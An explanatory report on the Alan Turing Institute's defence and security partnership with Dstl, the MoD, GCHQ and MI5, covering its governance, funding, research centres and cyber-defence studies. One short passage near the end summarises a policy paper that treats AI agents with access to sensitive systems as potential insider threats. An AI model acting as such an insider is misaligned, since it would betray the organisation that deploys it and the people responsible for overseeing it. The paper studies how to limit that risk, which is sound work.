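# The Alan Turing Institute's partnership with Dstl and the Ministry of Defence

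## How the partnership began, 2017 to 2021

The Alan Turing Institute ("the Turing") is the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2017 it has done research with the Ministry of Defence (MoD), the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), GCHQ, which intercepts communications, and MI5, the domestic security service. The Turing is a civilian institute, and most of its work in the partnership's early years was civilian too. The Turing's *Annual Report 2020-21* covers forecasts of Arctic sea ice, faster models of jet engines and a salad farm in an old air-raid shelter under Clapham. One of the institute's ten programme directors at the time was responsible for defence and security.

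### The bodies involved

The Turing is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, so it has members rather than shareholders. The members, which founded it in March 2015, are the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds research, and five universities: Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London. Its charitable object is to further education in the data sciences for the public benefit, particularly through research, knowledge exchange and public engagement. The Turing added AI to its remit in 2017, on a government recommendation.

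Neither the MoD nor any intelligence agency is a member of the Turing. Under the rules in force in 2021, each of the six members appointed one trustee, and these trustees had to outnumber the independent ones. The Turing's largest collaborators, its "strategic partners", had a separate board that advised the trustees on the content of research and how to put it to use. Formally, the defence bodies could therefore advise the Turing and pay it for work, but they had no trustee of their own. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* lists the same six members, but by then they could only nominate trustees. The board made the final choice, and there had to be at least as many independent trustees as nominated ones.

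Dstl does its own research, commissions more from companies and universities, and advises the MoD on what new technology can do for the armed forces. Its AI work ranges from machine learning on board Royal Navy ships to data science for intelligence analysts. Dstl's *AI and data science* describes the agency's policy of using outside suppliers whenever possible. The MoD, Dstl's parent department, is responsible for defence policy and the armed forces. GCHQ is separate from the MoD and answers to the foreign secretary. It intercepts communications and helps protect British networks from attack.

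### What each side wanted

GCHQ agreed in principle to work with the Turing in August 2015, before Dstl and the Ministry of Defence did and only a few days after the institute began operating. The University of Cambridge announced the agreement and the institute's first director in the same notice. GCHQ described a partnership on training and on methods of data analysis for "open access and commercial" settings, and said that the wider national security community would take part. The scope was modest and covered methods that anybody might use. GCHQ's director, Robert Hannigan, was mostly interested in people. In ITPro's *Alan Turing Institute and GCHQ embark on Big Data research*, he looked forward to GCHQ's researchers and their counterparts in defence working with the best in the field.

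Dstl's motives look much the same. In its 2018 notice *Using the power of data science to answer world-wide challenges*, Glen Hart, Dstl's technical lead for an early joint exercise, spoke of the brightest minds tackling defence's biggest data problems. Recruitment was evidently part of the attraction, since the notice also set readers a word puzzle whose answer related to what Dstl, GCHQ and the Turing were "looking for", followed by a link to vacancies for data scientists.

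The Alan Turing Institute gained access to real problems, as well as income, from its partners. It credited them with supplying real-world data on which researchers could test their methods, and with knowledge of the fields where those methods might be useful. The remark about data covers every partner, including a bank and a consultancy, so it is not evidence that GCHQ or Dstl supplied operational data.

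### The agreement of June 2017

The Turing announced the wider partnership on 28 June 2017. According to Research Professional News, the institute was to collaborate on data-science research with GCHQ and the MoD, with Dstl and Joint Forces Command taking part from the defence side. Joint Forces Command, which later became Strategic Command, ran the capabilities shared by the army, navy and air force.

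The partners said they would focus on data-science methodologies and techniques, and listed three other areas of joint interest: intelligent data systems, securing cyberspace, and data privacy and trust. These areas were broad enough to cover almost any data science work for a government, and did not commit the partners to a particular project. The main change from 2015 was that an understanding with one intelligence agency had become a programme with its own director and the MoD as a principal.

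That director was Mark Briers, who came from the customers' side. He had spent more than 16 years in the defence and security sector, where he directed research programmes in statistical data analysis. CogX's *Mark Briers* gives his doctoral subject at Cambridge as sequential Monte Carlo methods. These use large numbers of random samples to estimate something that changes over time and can't be observed directly, such as an aircraft's position from noisy radar signals.

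In 2019 Briers also took a chair at Cranfield University. Global Security Mag's *Cranfield joins forces with The Alan Turing Institute* reported that he would divide his time between Cranfield's secure site at Shrivenham and the Turing's headquarters in the British Library. A secure site had obvious practical appeal for a programme with defence and intelligence partners. A notice for a talk he gave that July, the University of Exeter's *Defence & Security at Turing* (2019), lists some of the programme's research at the time: cloud security, faster versions of a standard statistical sampling technique, and Arabic sentiment analysis, in which software judges the attitude that a text expresses. The sampling work could be used in any science, but the Arabic work has a more obvious use for an intelligence agency. Briers ran the programme until Tim Watson, a cyber security specialist, succeeded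 him in January 2022, according to Sims.

### MI5's part, and the single partner

The 2017 announcement did not mention MI5. In August 2022, MI5 and the Turing disclosed that they had been working together since 2017 within the same defence and security programme. The Stack presumed that this meant since the programme's launch.

They said they went public because MI5 wanted to work more closely with the institute and its academics, as ITPro's *MI5 reveals it has been working with an AI non-profit* also reported. The Turing draws on researchers across many universities, and MI5 would struggle to talk openly with them if it could not give its name. MI5 already used AI for tasks such as identifying dangerous weapons, according to UKAuthority's *MI5 and Alan Turing Institute unveil partnership*, and it wanted help keeping up with the state of the art. Its director general, Ken McCallum, said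 the clues to threats now lay in ever more fragmented data. Adrian Smith, the Turing's director, used nearly the same terms when he offered new ways to analyse such data.

The dates given for MI5's involvement do not quite match. In a later account of its history, the Alan Turing Institute (2024) described a strategic partnership with GCHQ, Dstl, the MoD "and more recently MI5". The public statements support two readings. MI5 may have worked with the programme from 2017 and joined the formal partnership afterwards, or "more recently" may refer only to when its involvement was disclosed.

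That wording also shows that the Turing counts all four bodies as one strategic partner. It had already grouped the other three in 2021, before MI5's involvement was public, when it named its five strategic partners as Accenture, the Gates Foundation, HSBC, Lloyd's Register Foundation and "Dstl/GCHQ/Ministry of Defence".

The single entry now covers bodies that answer to three different cabinet ministers, since MI5 comes under the home secretary. Dstl supports the armed forces, GCHQ gathers intelligence from communications, and MI5 investigates threats inside the country. When the Turing attributes a project to its defence and security partnership, an outside reader cannot tell which of them asked for the work, paid for it or received the results. The reader also cannot trace the money to a particular body, because it reaches the Turing through a trading subsidiary, Turing Innovations Limited,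 as income from the partnership as a whole. The 2021 entry was also incomplete, as it left out MI5 about four years into a collaboration that both sides now acknowledge.

### How the early work ran

Dstl's own part is most visible in the Data Study Groups, short events that the Turing likens to hackathons. An organisation brings a real problem, and a team of selected researchers tries to solve it. The events originally lasted five days. When the pandemic forced them online in 2020, the Turing extended the main work to two weeks and added up to two weeks of part-time preparation. For sensitive data, it built "data safe havens", closed cloud computing environments with a choice of five security levels, and used them routinely in the groups. The format was also used outside defence, and the first online event took challenges from a cancer research institute and a company that wanted to predict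 bakery sales.

Each challenge has a named owner, so here an outsider can attribute work to Dstl alone. In an early challenge, which Dstl publicised in February 2018, the agency asked whether machine learning could find weaknesses in computer code that a hacker might exploit. About seventy researchers from universities around the country attended the week-long event, though Dstl does not say how many worked on its challenge. Dstl's staff provided technical support. The agency expected to apply the results and to use them to decide where further work with the Turing would be worthwhile.

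A later challenge dealt with detecting hazardous chemical and biological contamination on surfaces. Dstl wanted a method that might be safer and more efficient than the existing ones. The study explored whether machine learning and data science could detect the contamination, alongside the development of new sensors. Dstl and the Defence and Security Accelerator, an MoD body that connects the ministry with outside innovators, supported the study, and partners from industry and universities took part.

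The Turing ran the problem as a Data Study Group and issued a final report on 11 February 2021. Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of research, lists the report under Dstl's name. In its summary, Dstl gives the aim and the hoped-for benefit, but it gives no accuracy figure and doesn't mention any detector entering service as a result. The phrase "could be safer and more efficient" is a reason for doing the study, not a finding.

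In February and March 2021, Dstl set the challenge for the first Reinforcement Learning Study Group, a variant of the format. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, rewarding it for good outcomes. Over three weeks, 19 participants explored ways to train such systems to play competitive virtual games. The Alan Turing Institute said the results could help Dstl improve military campaign planning, and it planned to publish them online later that year.

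Alongside these events the programme ran longer projects, though it is again unclear what each partner contributed. One project produced a public report on climate change and national security, in which a panel from several disciplines argued for better forecasting and early warning of instability. The programme also began collaborating with DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research agency, on misinformation, terrorism and humanitarian aid. GCHQ took interns through a Turing scheme for doctoral students, and Dstl has a visiting research scheme with the institute.

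Some of the expertise went to civilian use. Briers was lead scientist of the NHS COVID-19 app and led the work on a better algorithm for judging the distance between two phones, which the app adopted in October 2020. The algorithm used a Kalman filter, a technique for estimating a changing quantity from noisy signals that is closely related to the methods in his doctorate.

### Terms on length, secrecy, publication and ethics

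Public accounts of the partnership give little detail about its terms. Research Professional News reported no duration for the 2017 agreement, no rule on who may publish results and no arrangement for ethics review. The trustees' report for 2020-21 does not include these for the defence partners either. The lack of a duration is a little odd, because the same report gives a term of five years for the Alan Turing Institute's partnership with Accenture and an initial term of three years for its partnership with the Francis Crick Institute.

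The Turing published some of the partnership's work, with reports on at least one Dstl challenge and on climate security. But when it invited doctoral students to join its programmes, its *Enrichment scheme focus research areas appendix* (2023) described the defence and security work only at a high level, "due to the nature of the research". A student deciding whether to apply would have had to ask what the projects were and whether the results could go into a thesis.

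The published material on ethics covers the institute as a whole. The trustees' list of main risks for 2020-21 included the malicious or unintended use of AI that the Turing had developed, alone or with partners. They proposed to strengthen the institute's ethics processes and extended the audit and risk committee's remit to cover ethics. This material does not show who reviews a defence project, whether the reviewers need security clearance, or whether they can stop the project. Any published detailed conditions are most likely to be in the documents for individual funding rounds, such as the Alan Turing Institute's *Defence and Security Grand Challenge AI Security call for proposals 2024* (2024), which invited researchers to join a multi-year programme with government agencies.

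## The Defence AI Strategy, the joint research centre and the money, 2022 to 2025

The Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 15 June 2022, five years after the partnership with the Turing began. It is a plan for adopting AI across the armed forces and the ministry's offices. A month later Dstl and the Turing launched a joint research centre, which Dstl presented as part of the strategy.

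### What the strategy asked for

The MoD set itself four objectives: to become an "AI ready" organisation, to adopt AI quickly and widely, to strengthen the British companies and universities that work on defence AI, and to influence how the technology develops abroad. Much of the strategy deals with the ministry's own problems. The ministry admitted that it often curated its data badly or threw it away, that it risked a severe shortage of skilled staff, and that its procedures put off small suppliers. Every part of defence had six months to respond formally. The ministry planned to refresh the strategy after two years, in mid-2024.

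The strategy divides AI by how ready it is. "AI Now" covers mature methods that need little or no adaptation for military use, such as software that streamlines maintenance or helps analysts combine intelligence data. "AI Next" covers research that might later give the forces an edge in combat. The MoD expected its commands and departments to find and run AI Now projects themselves, but it planned to lead AI Next centrally, at least at first, because the technical and policy risks were higher.

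The Turing's part is mostly in research. The Ministry of Defence put half of its science and technology research budget into industry and academia, and it named the Turing among the centres of excellence that defence money and expertise help to shape. It wanted to exchange staff with the institute and planned to work with the Turing's data-centric engineering programme on digital models that would make new equipment less risky to design and test. The Turing had set up that programme with the Lloyd's Register Foundation in 2015, outside its defence and security work, so the ministry was evidently interested in the institute's civilian engineering research too.

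The ministry also accepted that academics want to know they are working with a responsible organisation. It promised to tell partners how and why it would use their algorithms, and to publish as much as it could about safeguards. These promises apply to partners in general. The main text of the strategy does not set a budget for the Turing or mention a research centre there.

### What the Defence AI Centre does

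The Defence AI Centre is a unit of the MoD, separate from the research centre at the Turing. It reached "initial operating capability", the military term for a first usable version, in April 2022. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre lists a core team from Defence Digital (which runs the ministry's information technology), Defence Equipment & Support (which buys equipment) and Dstl.

Its job is to promote AI across defence, to develop and scale up projects, and to provide shared services and expertise to units that want to use AI themselves. The MoD planned for it to write technical standards and a handbook for project teams, and to house the head of the ministry's new AI profession. It would also manage artificial datasets for outside developers to use when the real data was too sensitive to share.

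The Defence AI Centre has limited authority. According to the Ministry of Defence, AI in defence has no single owner. A separate Defence AI and Autonomy Unit sets policy on matters such as ethics and acceptable risk, and the armed services and other budget holders run most projects. The centre is the focal point for research and technical questions, where its work overlaps with Dstl's.

### The research centre at the Turing

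Dstl and the Turing launched their own centre on 14 July 2022. Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* (2022) calls it ARC-D and gives its initial name as the Defence Centre for AI Research, or DARC. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023-24* uses a third name, the Defence Artificial Intelligence Research centre, or DARe. The report gives no reason for the change, though ARC-D was awkwardly close to ARC, the institute's Applied Research Centre for Defence and Security.

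The dates also differ, with the Turing's report saying that DARe was established in January 2023, six months after the launch. The most likely explanation is that Dstl announced the centre in July and it started work in January. Dstl had expected the first academic posts to start in September 2022, so work may have started a few months late. Glen Hart spoke for Dstl about the centre under both names, which supports the view that they refer to the same centre.

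Dstl wanted the centre to study the basic problems that hold back military AI, including learning with little data, war gaming and ethics. It expected many of the results to benefit the wider economy. The Turing would host the centre in London and draw in researchers from universities around the country.

Dstl said the money for the centre came through the MoD's Chief Scientific Adviser. The Alan Turing Institute later described the centre as funded by Dstl. Both can be true if the adviser provided the money and Dstl paid it out, which would be an ordinary arrangement for an agency that commissions research for its parent ministry. On either account the money came from the defence side, so this is one of the few parts of the partnership's work that an outsider can attribute to the MoD and Dstl rather than to all four partners. The launch notice doesn't give the amount.

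Dstl expected the centre to create "at least 5 to 8" academic posts, with the potential for more. Three weeks earlier, Dstl (2022) had used the same words about a data research centre led by the University of Exeter. The number looks like a standard planning figure, so it is weak evidence of how many people the Turing later hired.

### Who does what

The MoD's head office sets AI policy, and its Chief Scientific Adviser funds the research centre. Dstl leads research on AI Next, runs the government's side of the joint venture with the Turing and supplies some of the Defence AI Centre's staff. The Turing carries out research and recruits academics. The Defence AI Centre helps research teams across the ministry turn promising ideas into tools the forces can use.

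The link between the Turing and the Defence AI Centre is the least clear part of this arrangement. The Turing's researchers seem unlikely to belong formally to the ministry's unit, although Dstl announced the research centre "as part of" both the strategy and the Defence AI Centre. The Defence AI Centre's account of its own organisation includes Dstl but not the Turing, and the research money came from elsewhere in the ministry. More plausibly, Dstl connects the two, since it has people in the Defence AI Centre and a joint project with the Turing. If so, the Turing's results would normally reach the forces through Dstl, though the strategy does not spell out that route.

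### The two innovation hubs

A further clue to the research centre's origins is a contract notice in which Dstl (2022) said it had a mandate to establish two "AI innovation hubs" at leading AI universities, as part of the initiative to create the Defence AI Centre. The contract paid for one of the hubs, which would work on preparing data for use in AI. It was worth £4.16 million and ran from 23 May 2022 to 31 March 2025.

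This hub is almost certainly the Defence Data Research Centre, which Exeter leads. Dstl announced the centre on 23 June 2022, the same day it published the contract notice, and gave it much the same task. Both the centre and the contract fall under a purchasing framework called Serapis. The notice doesn't mention Exeter, but the supplier, Frazer-Nash Consultancy, presumably held the contract and passed work on to the university's consortium. The consortium also includes the universities of Liverpool and Surrey and the Digital Catapult, a technology innovation centre.

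The Turing's centre was probably the other hub. Dstl announced it within three weeks of the Exeter one, linked both of them to the strategy and the Defence AI Centre, and mentioned the Exeter launch in its notice about the Turing. However, the Turing is not a university, although five universities are members. Dstl does not call the Turing's centre a hub in any of the three notices, so the connection is an inference.

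The £4.16 million, which is not the Turing's money in either case, comes to about £1.5 million a year for the Exeter-led work. If the Turing's centre cost roughly the same each year, which is only a guess, it would account for about a tenth of what the institute's trading company earned in 2024-25. Most of that income would then have to come from other work for the partnership.

### How the money reaches the Turing

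The defence and security partners pay Turing Innovations Limited, the wholly owned subsidiary through which the charity runs the programme. The accounts do not give a reason for this structure, but tax is a likely one. A charity's tax exemption covers trading that furthers its charitable objects, and paid work for a customer might not always qualify.

According to the Alan Turing Institute, the company took in £14.37 million and spent £14.07 million in the year to March 2025. It passes any surplus to the charity the following year, and in 2024-25 it handed over £980,110 from 2023-24.

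The company's surplus has shrunk while its income has grown. In 2022-23 it had £1.97 million left over from an income of £5.63 million, or 35%, compared with 2% in 2024-25. Some of the earlier surplus may have arisen because partners paid before the company did the work. Even so, a large rise in defence and security income has not given the Turing a large sum to spend elsewhere. The charity may benefit in other ways, such as by charging the company for staff and overheads. The company owed its parent £2.39 million at the end of March 2025, but the accounts do not give the reason.

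The Turing also gives some money to the government. The 2024-25 accounts list a grant of £477,337 to the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. They do not state its purpose.

The company brought in 29% of the group's total income of £48.97 million that year. The core grant from EPSRC was £17.8 million, or 36%. The Turing received about 81p through the company for every pound of core grant, up from about 56p two years earlier.

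The Turing can spend its core grant more freely than the company's income. The accounts class both as unrestricted, but the grant covers the institute's general running costs, including its rent at the British Library, while the company spends nearly all of its income on the defence and security programme. Losing either would hurt the Turing, but losing the core grant would affect every programme.

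EPSRC awarded the core grant in May 2024. It is worth £100 million over five years, from April 2024 to March 2029, and rises by £1 million a year from £18 million to £22 million. The Turing repaid about £0.2 million of the first year's payment, reducing it to £17.8 million. Some press reports call the grant £100 million a year, which is about five times too high. The actual annual grant is only about a quarter larger than the company's income, whereas a grant of £100 million a year would make defence and security income look minor.

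### Five years of contract income

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, has a longer series in its *Financial history*, based on figures the Turing supplies. It shows the institute's income from government contracts, as distinct from government grants. The table lists those figures alongside the income of Turing Innovations Limited.

| Year ending March | Government contracts | Turing Innovations Limited | Group's total income | Contracts as a share of total |
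|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £2.86m | up to £3.24m | £37.27m | 8% |
| 2022 | £2.67m | up to £3.39m | £51.07m | 5% |
| 2023 | £5.63m | £5.63m | £52.45m | 11% |
| 2024 | £9.02m | up to £11.59m | £45.04m | 20% |
| 2025 | £12.94m | £14.37m | £48.97m | 26% |

The company's figures for 2023 and 2025 are exact. For the other years, the table gives the whole group's trading income as an upper limit. The Turing counted all of the company's income as trading income in 2023 and 2025, and the upper limits are valid if it did the same in the other years. The Turing has since restated its total for 2024 as £44.2 million because it had to return £0.84 million of a grant to EPSRC.

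Contract income was flat until March 2022 and then rose almost fivefold in three years. The timing fits the Defence AI Strategy, but the strategy is unlikely to account for the whole rise, because the Alan Turing Institute also took on other defence and security work. Its report for 2022-23 describes a new centre for research on AI in cyber defence, another for policy work on emerging technology and security, and a three-year extension of funding for ARC, which takes on problems that need a quick answer and gives its partners software code and demonstrators. The accounts do not divide the income among these activities, so they do not show how much of the growth came from the centre that Dstl funds.

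The series is also a poor measure of defence money because it would include contracts with any part of government, and the Turing does paid work for civilian bodies. In 2022-23, for instance, Active Travel England commissioned the institute to build tools for planning walking and cycling schemes.

However, the Turing's income from government contracts in 2023 equals the company's income to the nearest £10,000, so the Turing probably reported all the company's income under that heading and other government work elsewhere. In 2025 the company earned £1.43 million more than the Turing's entire income from government contracts, so at least that much of the company's income must have come from other customers or been reported under another heading. The company's income is the better guide to the partnership in 2025, but it may include some money from outside the partnership.

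Neither figure covers all the defence work. DSO National Laboratories in Singapore works with the same programme but pays the Turing directly. It contributed £1.01 million in 2024-25, which the Turing records as grant income from a research partner.

### Which partner pays, and for how long

The Alan Turing Institute had nine strategic partners in 2024-25 and gives separate income figures for seven of them. These range from £42,236 from the Lloyd's Register Foundation to £1.53 million from NATS, the air traffic control company, and total £5.33 million. The institute gives no separate figure for "UK Defence and Security", although Turing Innovations Limited took in well over twice as much as the institute received from all seven partners.

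The accounts therefore do not show how much the MoD or Dstl pays, and describing the £14.4 million as MoD funding, or dividing it by four to get one partner's share, would be wrong. A figure for one partner would have to come from another kind of record, such as a contract notice, a parliamentary answer or a reply to a freedom of information request. Dstl's notice for the Exeter hub gives the supplier, dates and exact value, so a similar notice for the Turing would provide much of the missing information.

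The 2024-25 report still lists all four bodies as partners, but it gives no date or terms for any renewal of the 2017 agreement. The clearest evidence of a renewal is the three-year extension of ARC's funding in 2022-23, which would have taken the centre to 2025 or 2026, depending on when the extension began. The Turing did not name the funder or the amount.

The Institute received money from government contracts in every year from 2020-21 to 2024-25, which is consistent with an unbroken partnership. The separate funding for ARC and for the centre with Dstl suggests that the partners pay for particular centres and projects, each with its own term, under a loose general agreement. If so, the whole partnership may never have come up for renewal at one time.

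## What the partnership researches

The Turing's defence and national security programme has three research centres. The Defence AI Research Centre, funded by the MoD's side of the partnership, studies AI methods with military uses. The AI for Cyber Defence Research Centre develops software that protects computer networks, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) works on policy. Tim Watson, the institute's director of science and innovation for defence and national security, runs the programme.

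### The subjects set in 2022

When Dstl launched the Defence AI Research Centre, it gave six examples of what the centre would study: learning from little data, AI in war gaming, the limits of AI models, managing multiple sensors, human-centred AI, and ethics. It did not explain the military need for each, though most are easy to infer.

Image-recognition software usually learns from thousands of labelled pictures. An army may have only a handful of pictures of a new enemy vehicle, but it has to recognise the vehicle without waiting for more.

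In war gaming, officers test plans against an opponent. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes a shift from simulated opponents that follow a script to ones that use reinforcement learning to adapt. For example, an enemy AI might simulate an attack by a swarm of drones while a friendly AI adjusts the air defences in real time. An adaptive opponent can expose weaknesses in a plan that a scripted one would not.

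A radar can't look everywhere at once, so tracking a known aircraft leaves less time to search for others. *Optimal Policies Search for Sensor Management* (2009) treats this allocation problem as a "partially observable Markov decision process". At each step, a controller uses incomplete sensor readings to choose an action, such as where to point the radar, without knowing every target's true position. It has to choose actions that will work out well over time.

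The other three subjects concern how far people should rely on AI. A model may fail in conditions unlike those in its training data, so its users need to know its limits. They also need output they can understand and overrule, and the MoD needs to settle which decisions it should leave to people.

### How the themes changed

According to National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute announces new programme to defend UK against cyber-attacks*, by October 2025 the Turing described its defence work under three themes: AI security, protective sensing and strategic threat assessment. The institute also set up a "mission" to defend critical national infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The later list is closer to a set of jobs the government wants done than the 2022 list, which consists mostly of research problems.

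AI security means protecting AI systems themselves from attack. The Alan Turing Institute's 2024 call for proposals invited outside teams to run projects of three to six months on the security of models, their data and how they learn. The institute is also a founding member of the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership between government, industry and universities.

Strategic threat assessment is a vaguer label. The University of Oxford's *Consortium led by Michael McMahon granted funding by Alan Turing Institute* describes a project that fits it. The project aims to find early signs of "sub-threshold" activity, meaning hostile acts short of open conflict. The software would pick out the most important material and leave the complex judgements to human analysts. The Turing's defence programme paid for the first eight months, so the money probably came from the defence and security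 partners, but Oxford's notice does not link it to Dstl or the MoD.

Some of the 2022 subjects continue under new names. In a July 2026 job advert, the Alan Turing Institute listed the Defence AI Research Centre's fields as future sensing, space systems, human-machine teaming, synthetic environments and edge AI, which runs on the device that collects the data. Human-machine teaming is close to human-centred AI, and synthetic environments could well include war games. Learning from little data is no longer listed, though it may continue within other projects.

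The partnership's research on sensing seems to have grown. The centre has a new team that applies AI to radio signals. According to an advert from the Alan Turing Institute, the team detects, identifies and locates transmitters and combines data from several kinds of sensor. The defence and security partners set its tasks.

### Papers that credit Dstl

Papers that name Dstl as a funder are easiest to find in cyber defence, which was not among the six examples given in 2022. Papers crediting Dstl, the MoD or the centre are much harder to find on learning from little data or managing sensors. That research may be secret, unfinished or published without naming its funder. The cyber papers are relevant to one of the 2022 examples, the limits of AI models, because much of their content is about how trained software fails.

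*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) studies how to train an agent to defend a network using reinforcement learning. The agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action and learns to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, usually with later ones counting for less. Designers of cyber-defence agents tend to write "dense" rewards, which penalise every compromised machine and some defensive actions, such as restoring a machine. These give the agent constant feedback, but the designer has to guess how bad each event is relative to the others. "Sparse" rewards, which depend only on a few important outcomes, avoid most of the guessing but may give the agent too little to learn from.

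The researchers compared five reward schemes in two simulators. The simpler one, Yawning Titan, came out of a Dstl programme. They set it up as a chain of 2 to 50 machines, with an attacker that struck on 90% of its turns and never failed. The defender could scan the network, restore a machine and, in some tests, place a decoy. The other simulator, MiniCAGE, models an office-style network of 13 machines in three zones and gives the defender 145 possible actions. For each setting, the researchers trained 25 agents and tested them over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

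Bates and colleagues also needed a score that did not depend on the reward. Simulators normally count compromised machines at the end of a step, which misses any machine that the attacker compromises and the defender restores within the same step. They instead used the higher of two numbers, the machines compromised during the step or those compromised at its end. If the attacker compromised three machines and the defender restored one of them, the score was three.

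The table shows the average number of compromised machines per step, so lower is better. The Yawning Titan figures come from the tests that allowed decoys.

| Reward scheme | Yawning Titan, all tests | Yawning Titan, random turn order | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: reward for a secure network | 2.69 | 6.91 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse: penalty for the worst outcome | 10.29 | 12.54 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
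| Sparse: both of these | 2.00 | 4.50 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Dense: penalty per compromised machine | 6.29 | 11.75 | not tested | not tested |
| Dense: standard detailed scheme | 6.21 | 13.24 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, rewarding the agent for a secure network worked far better than the dense reward schemes. Penalising only the worst outcome worked badly, because an improving agent rarely reaches that outcome and so stops learning. Every scheme did worse when the attacker and defender acted in random order, which is closer to a real attack. On the 50-machine network with random turns, even the best scheme left an average of 18 machines compromised.

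The MiniCAGE results are more mixed than the paper's general recommendation of sparse rewards implies. The average improvement over the standard scheme is small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. The standard scheme did better in the worst 5% of cases. Agents trained with sparse rewards were much better at stopping attackers from gaining privileged access to the more important machines, but they let attackers disrupt the main operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the standard scheme. Someone mainly concerned with protecting that server might reasonably keep the standard scheme.

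Bates and colleagues credit Dstl and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with funding this work, and say it supports Dstl's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence project.

Other papers from the programme have different funders. *CybORG++* (2024), which introduced MiniCAGE as a faster and less error-prone version of an existing simulator, credits Dstl alone. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024), which concerns agents that can cope with networks of different shapes, credits GCHQ with funding the Turing's defence and security programme and Dstl with funding one author, Alberto Caron. These acknowledgements distinguish between partners that the Turing's accounts combine, but they don't give amounts.

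### The AI for Cyber Defence Research Centre

Chris Hicks and Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote the reward study, lead the AI for Cyber Defence Research Centre, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *To what extent can a computer network be actively managed and defended*. The centre originally emphasised reinforcement learning and now also works with large language models.

The military is interested in equipment that can protect itself from cyber attacks. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes defence-funded research on concepts for self-defending and self-recovering military platforms. It also reports that in 2024 Dstl formalised a collaboration on AI and cyber security with DARPA, the American defence research agency, and its Canadian counterpart. The eventual goal is fully autonomous defence, presumably because a ship or vehicle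 on operations may have no cyber specialist on board.

Moving an agent from a simulator to a real network is a large part of the problem. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 25 specialists from universities, companies and government, divides the difficulty into two gaps. The "virtualisation gap" is the difference between the simulated network, with its users and attackers, and the real one. The "modelling gap" comes from how designers turn the network into observations, actions and rewards. For example, some simulators show the agent which machines the attacker controls. Participants called these "magic" observations because no real monitoring tool could supply them.

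Hicks and colleagues also describe a practical test by Dstl, whose programme produced four simulators of increasing realism. Yawning Titan is the most abstract, and PalisAIDE, which runs on virtual machines and physical hardware, is the most realistic. One aim was to train an agent in PrimAITE, a mid-level simulator, and transfer it to PalisAIDE. The transfer had some success but took a lot of engineering. This is the closest this line of research has publicly come to a working military system, and the credit belongs to Dstl's wider programme, not the Turing. Dstl or the NCSC probably helped fund the paper by Hicks and colleagues, given the team's other grants.

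The centre's work now feeds into the infrastructure mission. In an August 2026 job advert, the Turing described a programme for old industrial systems that operators can't patch without risking disruption or losing their safety certification. Its researchers plan to build language-model agents that strengthen these systems against known weaknesses, and to test the agents on virtual copies. The Turing also lists an air traffic control project with NATS alongside the mission, so the defence programme includes civilian work that the four defence and security partners don't necessarily fund.

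### Smoke and Mirrors

Smoke and Mirrors is a tool for analysing malware that attacks "operational technology", the computers that control pumps, power switches and other physical equipment. Such malware often targets one type of controller and reveals little about its purpose unless that controller is present. Smoke and Mirrors imitates the controller, so analysts don't need the real device, which can cost hundreds of pounds.

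The Alan Turing Institute's *Update May 2025* (2025) describes how the first version worked. The analyst runs a suspicious file in an isolated environment. The tool intercepts the file's network traffic and presents the file with a set of imaginary devices. It identifies the protocol, the language industrial devices use to communicate, and sends back plausible replies, some from a language model. It keeps track of its earlier replies so the imaginary devices behave consistently. Finally, it reports what the malware tried to change, which helps operators quarantine the file and fix the weakness.

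The imitation only has to be good enough to keep the malware running. In May 2025 the tool recognised one protocol, Modbus TCP, and its developers planned to add more. Mavroudis (2025) announced the tool as open source that June in *Smoke and Mirrors*. The public code was a demonstration version, with the rest available on request.

The 2026 version is more systematic. According to the code page for the Alan Turing Institute's *Smoke and Mirrors*, it runs each sample many times with different simulated replies and maps how the malware's behaviour branches. The page does not mention a language model. When the team ran it on Triton, well-known malware aimed at industrial safety systems, the map showed functions that earlier expert analysis had missed. That result is impressive, but it comes from a single sample. The tool's public website gives a count of 28 processed samples, which does not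 show how often the tool finds something new.

The Turing does not name a funder for Smoke and Mirrors in its 2025 update or its annual report. The defence and security partners probably provided funding, since the team belongs to the defence programme and an NCSC researcher endorsed the infrastructure mission in the annual report. The core grant could also have paid for some of the work. One author of the 2026 version works for Australia's defence research agency, the Defence Science and Technology Group, not for Dstl.

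### The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security

Alexander Babuta, listed as the director of CETaS in Responsible AI UK's *Meet the Team*, belongs to a working group on the problems of using AI responsibly in sensitive fields, along with a GCHQ official and Steven Meers, who leads Dstl's technical strategy for AI. The group is one of the few public signs that the partners are working together on the ethical questions Dstl raised in 2022.

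*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a recent example of the policy work, considers what personnel security can teach organisations about AI systems that might act as insider threats. Employers already have methods for limiting the harm trusted staff can do, and an AI agent with access to sensitive systems raises a similar problem. Paul Martin is a former head of the government's centre for protecting national infrastructure. Sarah Mercer is a principal researcher in the Turing's defence programme and writes reports for CETaS, although this paper may not be an official product of the centre. The programme probably gave the paper some support, given her post, but that is weaker evidence than an acknowledgement.

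### AiTASHA

AiTASHA ("AI Intelligence Triage & Acquisition Support for Human-centred Analysis") is a project to help intelligence analysts decide what to read first. Analysts have little time and more data than they can examine. They also have to decide whether to collect more data, which may delay a warning or put somebody at risk. The planned system would recommend which existing data to review and which new data to collect, and the analyst would still make the assessment.

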